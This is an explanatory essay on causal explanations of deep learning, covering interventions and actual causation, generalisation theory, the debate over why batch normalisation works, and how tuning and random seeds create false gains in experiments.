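# Causal explanations of deep learning successes and failures, and what they mean for incident investigation

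## What would count as a causal explanation of what a neural network does?

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers. The input might represent the pixels of a photograph, the words of a question or the figures on a loan application, and the output might represent a label, a next word or a decision. The program consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a stored number, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The stored numbers are the network's weights, or parameters. The values the units produce for a given input are the network's activations. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers.

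Engineers choose the number of layers, the training data and the measure of success, but training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent. The network starts with random weights, so its first outputs are useless. A loss function measures how far each output is from the desired one. The training program then uses calculus to find a slope for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight changed slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If a weight is 0.8, its slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new value is 0.8 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.78. The program repeats this with further batches of examples, thousands or millions of times.

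Reinforcement learning is useful when nobody can supply the right answer for each input, but a person or program can score an attempt. The model produces attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and an update to the weights makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models typically start with next-word prediction on a huge body of text and add reinforcement learning afterwards. Nobody writes a rule such as "refuse the loan if the debt is high" at any point. A network may behave exactly as if it contained that rule, but the rule exists only as a pattern across the weights, so engineers cannot look it up.

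This is why people ask for causal explanations of networks but rarely of ordinary software. A causal explanation is an account of which factors, if changed, would have changed the outcome, and how.

### A complete record that explains little

A developer can store every weight and activation behind a neural network's output, then rerun the computation with any of them changed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that nobody has this kind of access to a brain. For a single output, the stored values and the network's arithmetic give complete causal information about the computation, because they determine what would have happened under any change to any value. This information can look like a causal explanation of what the network does.

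Yet people who have all of this still report that they don't understand the network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained result has millions of weights. They could explain the code to students but could not say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights. Neuroscientists studying the brain had already met the same problem. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) used artificial networks, in which every connection and training stimulus is known, to examine what it would mean to understand a circuit.

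An investigator can use the record to work out what would have happened if any given value had been different, but the record doesn't show which few changes would have altered the output. The number of candidates is enormous. A network with one million weights, small by current standards, has about half a trillion pairs of weights, and an outcome may depend on a pair even when it depends on neither weight alone.

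Lillicrap and Kording suspected that what many networks do can't be compressed into a short explanation. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found comparable rules for Go, where every short list leaves out much that matters. Recognising objects may be more like Go, because the world is full of arbitrary facts (balloons are rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them) and a network has to store them to recognise objects well. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advised trying to understand the training recipe, which is short, rather than the weights.

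That argument gives reason to doubt that a whole network can be described compactly, though the people who made it allowed that someone might one day manage it. It gives less reason to doubt that a single output can be explained. A network may refuse a loan because of two figures in the application, even if the network itself has no short description.

### Setting a value instead of observing it

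Picking out the changes that matter requires a precise definition of a change. Most of the literature uses the intervention, which sets one factor to a chosen value and lets the rest of the system respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates it with a gas grill. One equation makes the flame depend on the gas level and the igniter, and another makes the cooking of the meat depend on the flame. An intervention on the flame replaces its equation with "flame = low". The meat then comes out rare, but the gas knob stays where it was, because an intervention affects only what depends on the factor that was set.

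The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for this operation, to distinguish it from observing that X equals x. The standard example, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so a low reading is evidence that a storm is coming, and P(storm | low reading) is higher than P(storm). Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the chance of a storm, so P(storm | do(low reading)) equals P(storm).

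The philosopher James Woodward set out the conditions for a clean intervention on X to test its effect on Y. The intervention alone must fix the value of X. It must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X, or share a cause with Y that affects Y by such a route, and it must leave the other causes of Y unchanged. These conditions are easy to break in practice. If an applicant lowers her debt by paying off and closing her oldest credit card, she may also shorten her credit history, and if the bank's decision changes, nobody can say which change caused it. An analyst can avoid this problem by editing only the debt field in a copy of her file and running the model again. The analyst then learns how the model treats files, which is narrower than learning how the applicant's life would have gone with less debt.

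The difference between observing a value and setting it also applies inside the network. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a fact such as the applicant's region from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network's later layers may not use it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that interpretability research tends to produce false positives of this kind. Activation patching tests whether the information is used by changing the internal value and checking whether the output changes.

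### General causes and singular causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) distinguishes general (or type) causation from singular causation, also called token or actual causation. Its example of a general claim is "Drowsy driving causes crashes", which is about a kind of event, and its example of a singular claim is "The drought caused the famine", which is about one drought and one famine. With neural networks, the general question is why networks of some kind fail, and the singular question is why a particular network produced a particular output on one occasion.

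A general cause of a model's outputs doesn't necessarily explain a particular output. Take a loan model that refuses an application if the debt is high or the credit history is short, and suppose half of all applicants have a short history, regardless of their debt. If everyone's debt were set to low, the model would refuse 50% of them; if it were set to high, it would refuse all of them. High debt is therefore a general cause of refusal, with an effect of 50 percentage points. Now take one applicant who has both high debt and a short history. Setting her debt to low would have no effect, because the model would still refuse her for her short history. If someone gave her the general finding as the reason for her refusal, she wouldn't learn what she most needs to know, that paying off the debt won't get her the loan.

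Singular causal claims also depend on a contrast. The same encyclopedia entry describes a man who smokes a pack a day and develops lung cancer. Smoking a pack rather than nothing seems to be a cause of his cancer, but smoking a pack rather than two does not. The question "Why did the model refuse her?" also needs a contrast, because the explanation of why it refused her rather than approving her may differ from the explanation of why it refused her rather than passing the file to a clerk.

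### Two sufficient reasons for one refusal

The but-for test, the oldest test for a singular cause and the one courts use, counts a factor as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose D = 1 means high debt, H = 1 means short history and R = 1 means refusal, with R = max(D, H). For the applicant with both problems, D, H and R are all 1. If D were 0, R would still be 1 because of H, and if H were 0, R would still be 1 because of D. The test therefore identifies no cause of the refusal, even though the high debt and short history fully account for it.

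An outcome is overdetermined when two or more factors were each enough to produce it, so removing one changes nothing. This can mislead anyone who investigates a network by altering one thing at a time, because repeated negative results can mean either that the factors don't matter or that the others make up for whichever one is removed.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a repair, the third version of a definition that he and Pearl first published in 2001. It applies to a stated set of variables and equations. A set of factors X, with the values it actually had, is a cause of an outcome when three conditions hold:

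1. The factors had those values and the outcome occurred.
2. Some other setting of X would have prevented the outcome, possibly while certain other variables stay frozen at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Debt alone fails the second condition. The only other factor available to freeze is credit history, and when it is held at its actual value, "short", the model refuses whatever the debt. History alone fails for the same reason, since the model also refuses whenever debt is high. The pair passes because setting both D and H to 0 makes R 0, while changing either one alone does not. The cause of the refusal is therefore high debt together with short history, and each is part of a cause. If the rule had been "refuse only if both hold", each factor would have been a cause by itself under the but-for test. The two earlier versions of the definition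 call each factor a cause under either rule, so they do not capture this difference.

The permission to freeze variables becomes important when the order of events matters. Suppose the software checks debt first and stops as soon as it finds a reason to refuse. For this applicant, the history check never fires. If we freeze that fact and set the debt to low, the refusal disappears, so high debt now counts as a cause by itself, and the short history is not even part of a cause. Philosophers call this preemption, and their stock example is two children throwing rocks at a bottle, where one rock arrives first. Both versions of the loan software give the same answer to every possible application, so queries from outside can't distinguish them, even though the cause of this refusal differs between them.

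In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern add a measure of how responsible each cause is for an outcome. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that factor. In the original loan example, the refusal would depend on the debt if the history had been long, so N = 1 and the debt has degree 1/2, as does the history. In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch before a given vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. The degrees need not add up to 1; under the "only if both" rule, each factor has degree 1, for a total of 2. The measure also relies on the 2001 definition, which counts debt and history as separate causes rather than parts of one.

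Halpern himself says he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of cause is the right one, only that it is useful. The encyclopedia's survey of causal models finds that no analysis so far matches intuition in every case. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the Halpern-Pearl definition with a rival, the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which asks whether a factor was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome and so counts debt and history as separate causes. Andreas and Guenther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, offer another rival that handles overdetermination by removing information about which events occurred, whereas Halpern and Pearl suppose that events did not occur.

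A deeper limit is that the verdict depends on the chosen variables. If the loan model is given a variable for "refused on both grounds at once" and one for each ground alone, even the 2015 definition makes debt and history causes individually. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl defend this dependence as a merit, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model best represents the matter at hand. That seems right for the loan example, where everyone can see the variables. But for a trained network, most of the work is deciding which of millions of numbers, or which combinations of them, should be variables, and the definition doesn't help with that choice. The search also takes a lot of computation. Among 100 candidate factors there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to try, and algorithms for finding the causes of a single failure have to deal with this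 growth.

### Four places a cause can lie

Suppose a trained network, rather than a written rule, refused the applicant. One possible cause is something in the input, such as her debt, her history, or a mistyped figure. An analyst can easily test this by editing the file and running the network again.

A cause can also lie in the network's internal computation. For example, an intermediate value might rise with any sign of risk and trigger a refusal once it passes some level. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a mechanistic explanation to be localised, compositional (built from parts that fit together), predictive on new examples and testable by interventions. It adds that any such explanation holds for a particular behaviour and range of examples, so a mechanism found in one refusal may not produce the next.

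The cause may also lie in how the network was trained. If the bank's old records contained few people with short histories who repaid their loans, the network had few examples from which to learn that such people exist. The matching intervention is to change the records and retrain the network, which takes far more work than editing a file. The result is also harder to interpret, because a second training run can differ from the first by chance alone.

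Finally, causes can lie in the surrounding system and the organisation that runs it. The bank chose the cut-off score, bought the data feed that supplied the debt figure, and removed the clerk who used to review refusals. Omissions can also be causes. On the interventionist view, a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death, since watering would have saved it, and a bank's failure to test its model on applicants with short histories can be a cause in the same way. Under theories that require a physical process running from cause to effect, omissions are not causes. An investigator who adopted such a theory could not name a missing safety check as a cause, which is a good reason for investigators not to adopt one.

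The debt figure, the intermediate value, the old records and the missing clerk can all be causes of the same refusal, much as a struck match and the oxygen around it are both needed for a flame. People usually call the match the cause and the oxygen a background condition, but which factor they call the cause depends largely on what they want to use the explanation for.

Scientists mostly want general causes that will also hold for networks not yet built. An accident investigator asks what produced one particular outcome, but does so to prevent the next one, and will therefore favour factors that somebody can change. A regulator has to decide whether a system may stay in use and who answers for the harm, and knowing the cause is not enough to settle the second question. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected, given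 what it knew before acting. Their example is a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live round has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. They note that legal blame may depend on what the agent should have known rather than what it knew. By that standard, a bank that never tested its model can't escape blame by saying it didn't know whom the model would refuse.

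## How much of deep learning's success can theory explain?

A network generalises when it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data. Theorists usually measure this by the generalisation gap, which is the error rate on new examples minus the error rate on the training examples. A network that mislabels none of its training photographs and 14% of new ones has a gap of 14 percentage points.

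For decades the standard explanation of a small gap was that the model was too simple to memorise its data. A straight line can't pass through fifty scattered points, so if a line does fit fifty points, the pattern is probably real and the fifty-first point will probably lie near it too. Statistical learning theory turns this into a guarantee. Let |H| be the number of different networks that training could return, n the number of training examples, and d a small chance that the examples were unrepresentative. Then, with probability at least 1 − d, the gap is at most

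√((ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / 2n)

The guarantee weakens as |H| grows, because with more candidates it becomes likelier that one of them fits the examples by luck.

A network with 1.6 million weights of 32 bits each has 2^51,200,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 35.5 million. If d is 0.05, ln(1/d) is only about 3, and with 50,000 training images the formula gives √(35,500,000 / 100,000), or about 19. The gap can never exceed 1, so a guarantee that it is below 19 is useless. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would require either cutting the network to about 45 weights or enlarging the training set to about 1.8 billion images.

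A loose bound doesn't show that the idea behind it is wrong. But a 2016 experiment ruled out the possibility that a better calculation would show that training can reach only a small, simple part of H.

### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, so a frog might be labelled "truck". A network with 1,649,402 weights still matched 100% of the training labels, but it got only 9.78% of the test images right, about what guessing would give. When trained in the same way on the true labels, the same network also matched 100% of the training labels and got 85.75% of the test images right. Networks could even fit images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million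 photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network matched 95.2% of the random labels.

This was an intervention on the labels. The gap rose from 14 points to 90 while the architecture, the number of weights and the training method stayed the same. An explanation based only on those three things predicts the same gap in both cases, so it can't explain why one gap was small. This rules out two classical measures of a model's capacity as explanations: VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way, and Rademacher complexity, which almost directly measures how well the class fits random labels. It also rules out uniform stability, a limit on how much replacing one training example can change the result, because that limit doesn't depend on the labels. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, random labels should have produced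 a high training error if the class had been simple, but they produced almost none.

Engineers use techniques called regularisers to discourage memorising. These help, but most of the success remains without them. When Zhang and colleagues switched off two regularisers, a penalty on large weights and the use of randomly cropped copies of the images, test accuracy fell from 89.05% to 85.75%.

### Why more weights can help

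Statisticians had long expected test error to follow a U-shaped curve as a model grows, falling while the model learns the real pattern and rising once it starts to fit noise. In many experiments, the error then falls a second time after the model has more than enough weights to fit all the training data, which is called double descent. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates it using networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong.

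Test error peaks when the model can only just fit its training data, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) explains. Suppose the truth is y = x, and the two training points are (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.3), so the second is 0.2 too high. A line has two adjustable numbers, and exactly one line passes through both points. Its slope is 3, and at x = 5 it predicts 13 instead of 5. With more adjustable numbers than points, infinitely many curves pass through both, and a training method that favours small weights can pick one that swings less. The same reasoning explains the result in the paper's title. Extra data can make a model of fixed size worse by bringing it to the point where it can only just fit.

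Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces double descent back to at least 1989 and reproduces it with a linear model, so it is neither new nor specific to neural networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) doubts its practical relevance, because the effect depends on measuring complexity by the number of weights and generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. The paper also credits the effect with prompting researchers to rethink some core principles. That seems fair. Double descent removes the objection that more weights must mean more memorising, but it doesn't explain why training produces one perfect fit rather than another.

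Researchers call a preference for some solutions over others an implicit bias when it is not written into the training objective. Zhang and colleagues suggested that this bias might come from stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which works on small random batches. In linear models, this method finds a fit with small weights. Wilson cites two experiments as evidence against stochastic gradient descent being the main reason that networks generalise. In one, gradient descent on the whole data set at once did nearly as well. In the other, researchers drew random weights until the weights fit the training data, and the resulting networks still generalised competitively.

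Stochastic gradient descent therefore seems to fail the but-for test. Wilson explains this by arguing that, among the weight settings that fit real data, those that generalise vastly outnumber those that don't, so almost any search will find one. He accepts that the method can still improve generalisation, so this looks like a case of overdetermination.

### Testing forty candidate causes

If some kind of simplicity causes good generalisation, a measure of the corresponding complexity should be low in networks with small gaps between training and test performance and high in networks with large ones. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 such measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven training and design choices, including depth, width and learning rate (the step size), with three options for each, which gave 3^7 = 2,187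 networks on CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second data set brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training each network at about the same loss, because otherwise the loss alone could have predicted much of the gap.

Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by how well it ranked the networks by their generalization gaps. A score of +1 means that it ordered every pair correctly, −1 that it reversed every pair, and 0 that there was no relationship. A high score doesn't establish that the measure causes the gap, since greater depth might change both. A measure that recorded only depth would have scored 0.362. They therefore also calculated the score when only one setting changed at a time, which lowered the depth-only measure's score to 0.11.

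Some established theories did badly. The number of weights scored −0.175, so larger networks tended to have smaller gaps. A measure of how strongly each layer can stretch its input, taken from a well-known theoretical bound, scored −0.537. It was informative mainly because it ranked networks in the wrong order so consistently. Measures of sharpness did best, with one version scoring 0.484. They record how easily small changes to the weights spoil the network's fit to its training data.

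The closest thing to a causal test was checking whether a measure still carried information about the gap once the analyst knew up to two of the training settings. That version of sharpness scored only 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the true gap itself, with random noise of about five percentage points added, scored only 0.050. Jiang and colleagues called their method a small step towards establishing causes, which is about right, because they could control the training settings but could not set a network's sharpness directly and leave everything else alone.

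Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to judging measures by their average results. A measure that is right about learning rate and wrong about depth can have a respectable average, but it can't be the cause of the generalisation gap in both cases. They tested whether each of 24 measures could predict which network had the larger gap, using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, and judged each measure by its worst result. By that standard, no measure beat a coin flip, and each failed completely under some change to the experiment. Most reliably predicted the effect of extra training data, but none was reliable for every change of width and depth. *Position* (2025) also argues that many generalisation measures are fragile.

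Judging a measure by its worst case is severe, since it can fail that test and still be useful almost everywhere. Still, Dziugaite and colleagues have a good example of how a measure can track the gap without causing it. In it, a simple classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Doubling every weight changes none of its answers, so the error rate stays the same, but one standard bound on that error rate doubles because it is proportional to the size of the weights. The size of the weights is an effect of the data and the training.

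### Wilson's case that the old theory was enough

Wilson thinks that the random-label experiment refuted only some of the old theory. He points to a version of the earlier bound, also decades old, that doesn't count every possible network equally. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each possible network h a share P(h) of a total of 1. The bound then becomes

√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d)) / 2n)

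If every network gets an equal share, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H| and the bound is again a useless 19. If the analyst instead gives larger shares to networks with short descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits in the network's compressed file, however many weights it had before compression. With 50,000 images, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a gap of at most about 0.08.

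This version distinguishes real labels from random ones. Recording one random choice among ten classes takes 3.32 bits, so a network that reproduces 50,000 random labels can't normally be compressed below about 166,000 bits. The bound on its error rate is then about 1.07, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. That is the correct result, since the network has learned nothing that would help it label new examples. For real labels, Wilson cites a 2022 result that guaranteed, with at least 95% probability, an error rate of no more than 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

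He also reproduces the supposed mystery without a neural network, using a polynomial with powers of x up to 150 and a penalty that grows with each power. The polynomial fits a simple pattern with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. A model that can memorise anything can therefore still be biased towards a simple solution when one is available.

Wilson seems to be right that good generalisation by huge networks contradicts no theorem, but it is less clear that he has explained it. The bound applies once training has produced a network that fits the data and compresses well, and it doesn't explain why training produces such networks. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. He also says it isn't entirely clear why neural networks learn useful internal representations of images and text so efficiently,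 an ability he considers much more distinctive of deep learning than double descent.

### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) accept that networks favour simple functions, but ask how training causes this. They argue that a theory of the training process, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging, and offer five lines of evidence.

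Some of what theory can explain comes from simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly. If the units only multiply and add, the network reduces to a chain of matrix multiplications. For suitable data and starting weights, theorists can then calculate the whole learning curve, which shows that the network learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest. Another simplification treats the output as a linear function of small changes to the weights. It accurately predicts test error for networks that behave this way. Most networks also develop new internal features during training, which this model leaves out, so it often overestimates how much data they need.

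Other theorists study what happens as layers become infinitely wide, much as physicists study a gas as if it had infinitely many molecules. If the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width, the internal features barely change during training, but if the weights shrink faster, in proportion to 1/width, the features adapt to the data. Many theorists believe that practical networks approximate infinite ones, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet stated this precisely or proved it.

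Researchers have also found regularities by measurement. The best known are scaling laws, in which a model's test loss falls as a power of its size, training data or compute. If the exponent for size were 0.1, a model ten times larger would have about 21% less loss. The laws are useful for planning, but no theory can reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks.

A more surprising regularity is that when a typical network trains on its whole data set at once, the largest curvature of its loss climbs to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays there. Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Suppose the loss for one weight w is λw²/2, where λ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent changes w to (1 − ηλ)w, so if λ is above 2/η, w overshoots zero and ends up further away after every step. If η is 0.01, the threshold is 200, and a curvature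 of 210 gives a multiplier of −1.1, which moves w 10% further from zero each step. Theorists can explain why the curvature stops climbing in real training. The overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. They don't yet have a quantitative explanation of why the curvature climbs in realistic networks.

The most practical results concern training settings. In the usual set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so engineers can't copy it from a small model to a large one. A method called μP rescales the starting weights and learning rates with width, so that the best learning rate before rescaling stays nearly constant. Engineers can then tune a narrow model and reuse the result on a wide one, which takes less compute than tuning the wide model directly. The mathematics covers very wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary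 widths.

The remaining evidence is that differently built networks often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Researchers can accurately predict how such generators behave by assuming that they rely on local detail and adapt to geometric structure. The internal representations of language and vision models also become more similar as the models improve, but the degree of similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

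Simon and colleagues describe present understanding of deep learning as primitive and say that theory plays little part in its daily practice. They also list as an open question whether training minimises any precise kind of complexity. One objection is that decades of work should already have produced a theory. They reply that researchers now have far better systems to measure, that many more people are working on the problem, and that major sciences usually take decades to develop.

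*Quick paper review*, a critical response on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes learning mechanics as a theory of important aspects of deep learning rather than of deep learning as a whole. The evidence supports that description. Scaling laws, curvature and the transfer of learning rates are successes, and each gives numbers that experimenters can check. Together they don't yet explain why a large language model can do what it does, and they can't settle whether the forecast in the reviewed paper's title is right.

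### Could a theory of averages explain one failure?

The best CIFAR-10 networks in the random-label study misclassified about 11% of the 10,000 test images. A complete theory of generalisation might predict that error rate before training, but it wouldn't identify which images would be misclassified or explain why the network mistook a particular frog for a truck. Simon and colleagues want accurate predictions of average behaviour and say that a useful theory should leave some things out.

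Averages give some information about individual cases. Suppose a theory showed that mislabelled training data raised a network's error rate from 11% to 20%. At least 9 of every 20 errors would then not have happened with clean labels, so the bad labels would have at least a 45% chance of being a but-for cause of an error picked at random. That figure could help someone decide whether to pay for cleaner data. It is much less useful to an investigator explaining one error, because it is the same for every error.

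The bounds also assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data, and failures in use often happen because the new examples are different. On such examples, two networks with equal test scores can behave quite differently, and a guaranteed error rate of 16.6% does not apply to either.

Theory is better at explaining failures in the training run itself. Suppose a company tunes the learning rate on a narrow model, copies it to a much wider one in the usual set-up, and gets a poor result. Theory can explain that the learning rate was likely too high for the new width, and can identify a change that would probably have prevented the problem, because it deals with learning rate, width and loss. A network's refusal of a loan applicant, however, depends on what the network had learned to detect in her file. Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics is too low-level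 to answer such questions of meaning by itself, and they look to research on the mechanisms inside trained networks for help.

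## Do the field's experiments show what causes its gains?

Where theory doesn't provide an answer, researchers can train one network with a new technique and another without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. This is an intervention on the training recipe, so if the difference is larger than chance would produce, the technique caused it. But the comparison doesn't test the inventors' explanation of why the technique works, which can be wrong even when the gain is real. Batch normalisation, introduced in 2015, is a well-documented example. Within three years, most deep learning models used it by default.

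### An explanation that fitted the evidence

Batch normalisation rescales the numbers that pass between layers. For each unit, it subtracts the mean of the unit's values across a training batch and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. If a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four images, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the values become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies them by one learned number and adds another, so training can restore the original scale if that works better.

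*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) tested the method on ImageNet. The original network needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. With batch normalisation alone it needed 13.3 million, and with seven further changes it needed 2.1 million. One of the seven was a learning rate five times as high, which made the original network's weights grow too large for the computer to store. Batch normalisation was therefore a but-for cause of any benefit from the higher rate. But Ioffe and Szegedy made all seven changes together, so their results don't show how much of the last sixfold speed-up came from the learning rate rather than the other six changes, such as better shuffling of the training images.

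Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the benefit of batch normalisation to reducing a problem they called internal covariate shift. Each training step changes the weights in the early layers, which changes the inputs to later layers, so the later layers have to keep readjusting. Batch normalisation holds the mean and spread of those inputs steady, so the later layers should need to readjust less. As evidence, Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network to read handwritten digits and plotted the inputs to one typical unit. With batch normalisation, the inputs drifted much less and the network was more accurate. These results fit the explanation, but they would also appear if batch normalisation steadied the inputs and separately improved training, just as low air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm.

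### Putting the harm back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalisation helps by reducing covariate shift. If it does, putting the shift back should remove the benefit. They trained three versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-10: a standard one, one with batch normalisation, and one with batch normalisation followed by random noise. The noise shifted and stretched every unit's values by amounts that changed at each training step, which made the later layers' inputs less stable than in the standard network. The noisy version still trained almost as well as the one with batch normalisation alone, and much better than the standard one. The noise was strong enough to matter, because the same amount stopped the standard network from training at all.

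Santurkar and colleagues also measured the shifts that weight updates produce, since these may differ from random noise. For each layer, they compared the slopes of the loss before and after an update to the earlier layers. The more the slopes change, the more the layer has to readjust. Networks with batch normalisation often showed more of this change than networks without it. A 25-layer network whose units only multiply and add had almost no shift without batch normalisation. Adding it produced a great deal of shift, yet the network trained far better. Together with the noise experiment, these results make the original explanation hard to defend, at least for the kinds of network they tested.

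### Explanations still in play

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so that its slopes change less abruptly and a large training step is less likely to overshoot. They found that the slopes were far more stable with batch normalisation, by a factor of nearly 100 early in training, which would explain why it allows higher learning rates. Other ways of rescaling that they tried made the layer inputs shift more than no rescaling did, yet smoothed the loss and trained networks about as well as batch normalisation did. This is further evidence against covariate shift as the explanation, but weaker evidence for smoothness, because the experiments didn't change smoothness while holding everything else fixed.

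Part of the supporting mathematics has since proved wrong. Santurkar and colleagues had claimed to prove that batch normalisation puts the initial weights nearer to a good solution. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (Dannemann and Junike, 2025) gives a counterexample with one unit and three training examples. Its two starting weights, 1 and 3, are already the best setting without batch normalisation. If the claim were true, they would also be a best setting with batch normalisation, but they aren't. The paper's title overstates the result, since one counterexample shows only that the advantage isn't guaranteed. The counterexample also doesn't affect the noise experiment or the measurements of smoothness.

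*Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) offers an explanation that doesn't rely on covariate shift, an idea it describes as vague and hard to falsify. According to the summary of its experiments in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (Potgieter, Mouton and Davel, 2025), a few activations grew uncontrollably in the deeper layers of networks without batch normalisation. Batch normalisation prevented this, which allowed higher learning rates. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the method's benefits to separating the length of a unit's weights from their direction, so that training can adjust each on its own. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another explanation, for residual networks, where information can skip over layers. In this explanation, batch normalisation makes these networks rely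 on the shorter routes early in training. Several of these explanations could be true at once. For instance, runaway activations and a rough loss may be two descriptions of the same obstacle to a high learning rate.

Potgieter and colleagues report no consensus on how batch normalisation works, and their experiments show how hard it is to isolate a mechanism. On CIFAR-10, networks with batch normalisation classified 86.0% of test images correctly and networks without it 79.4%, although both fitted the training data almost perfectly. But the normalised networks started with a learning rate ten times as high, because the researchers had tuned each kind of network separately. Separate tuning is a fair way to compare performance, but it can't separate the direct effect of batch normalisation on generalisation from the effect of the higher learning rate.

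The original explanation survives in teaching. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still presents covariate shift as the problem that batch normalisation solves.

### Speculation, bundled changes and ablation

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, accused the field of four faults. Papers present speculation as explanation. Batch normalisation was a leading example, because the 2015 paper never specified how to measure internal covariate shift, yet a later paper described it as well known that this shift makes deep networks hard to train. Papers also introduce several changes at once without finding out which of them produced the gain. Some use mathematics to impress. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, included a perhaps unnecessary theorem whose proof turned out to be wrong. Others use misleading language.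 For example, calling a skin cancer classifier "dermatologist-level" obscures that dermatologists work in varied and changing circumstances, while the classifier had low error only on images similar to its training data.

Lipton and Steinhardt counted their own papers among those with these faults and said that they weren't offering a balanced survey. They chose examples from established researchers, so the examples show that even they make these mistakes, but not how often.

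Researchers usually try to separate the effects of bundled changes by ablation, removing one component at a time to see what changes. Lipton and Steinhardt want more ablation but warn that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. Dropout, for example, is an older technique that switches off random units during training to discourage memorising. In their ImageNet experiments, Ioffe and Szegedy removed it from their batch-normalised network without harm. Someone who saw only that ablation might conclude that dropout does nothing. Ioffe and Szegedy thought that batch normalisation has some of the same effects as dropout, which would make this a case of overdetermination.

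In the same year, Sculley, Snoek and colleagues argued in *Winner's Curse?* that the field's rigour had not kept up with its pace, because researchers focused on beating earlier results. They asked researchers to tune all the methods they compare, old and new, to run ablations, to break results down by type of data, and to report negative findings.

### How tuning and luck create false gains

Suppose an old method and a new one both reach 90% accuracy at a learning rate of 0.01, 92% at 0.03 and 89% at 0.1. A researcher tries all three rates with the new method and reports its best result, 92%, but runs the old method only at 0.01, the rate an earlier paper used, and reports 90%. The two-point gain comes entirely from the learning rate.

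Luck can also produce a false gain. A number called the seed determines a training run's random starting weights and the random order of its examples. Suppose that an old method and a new one both average 90%, and that results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the researcher runs each method once, the new one will look at least half a point better about 24% of the time. If the researcher runs each method with ten seeds and compares the averages, this happens about 1% of the time. If the researcher tries 20 seeds for the new method, reports the best result, and runs the old method once, the false gain averages about 0.9 points.

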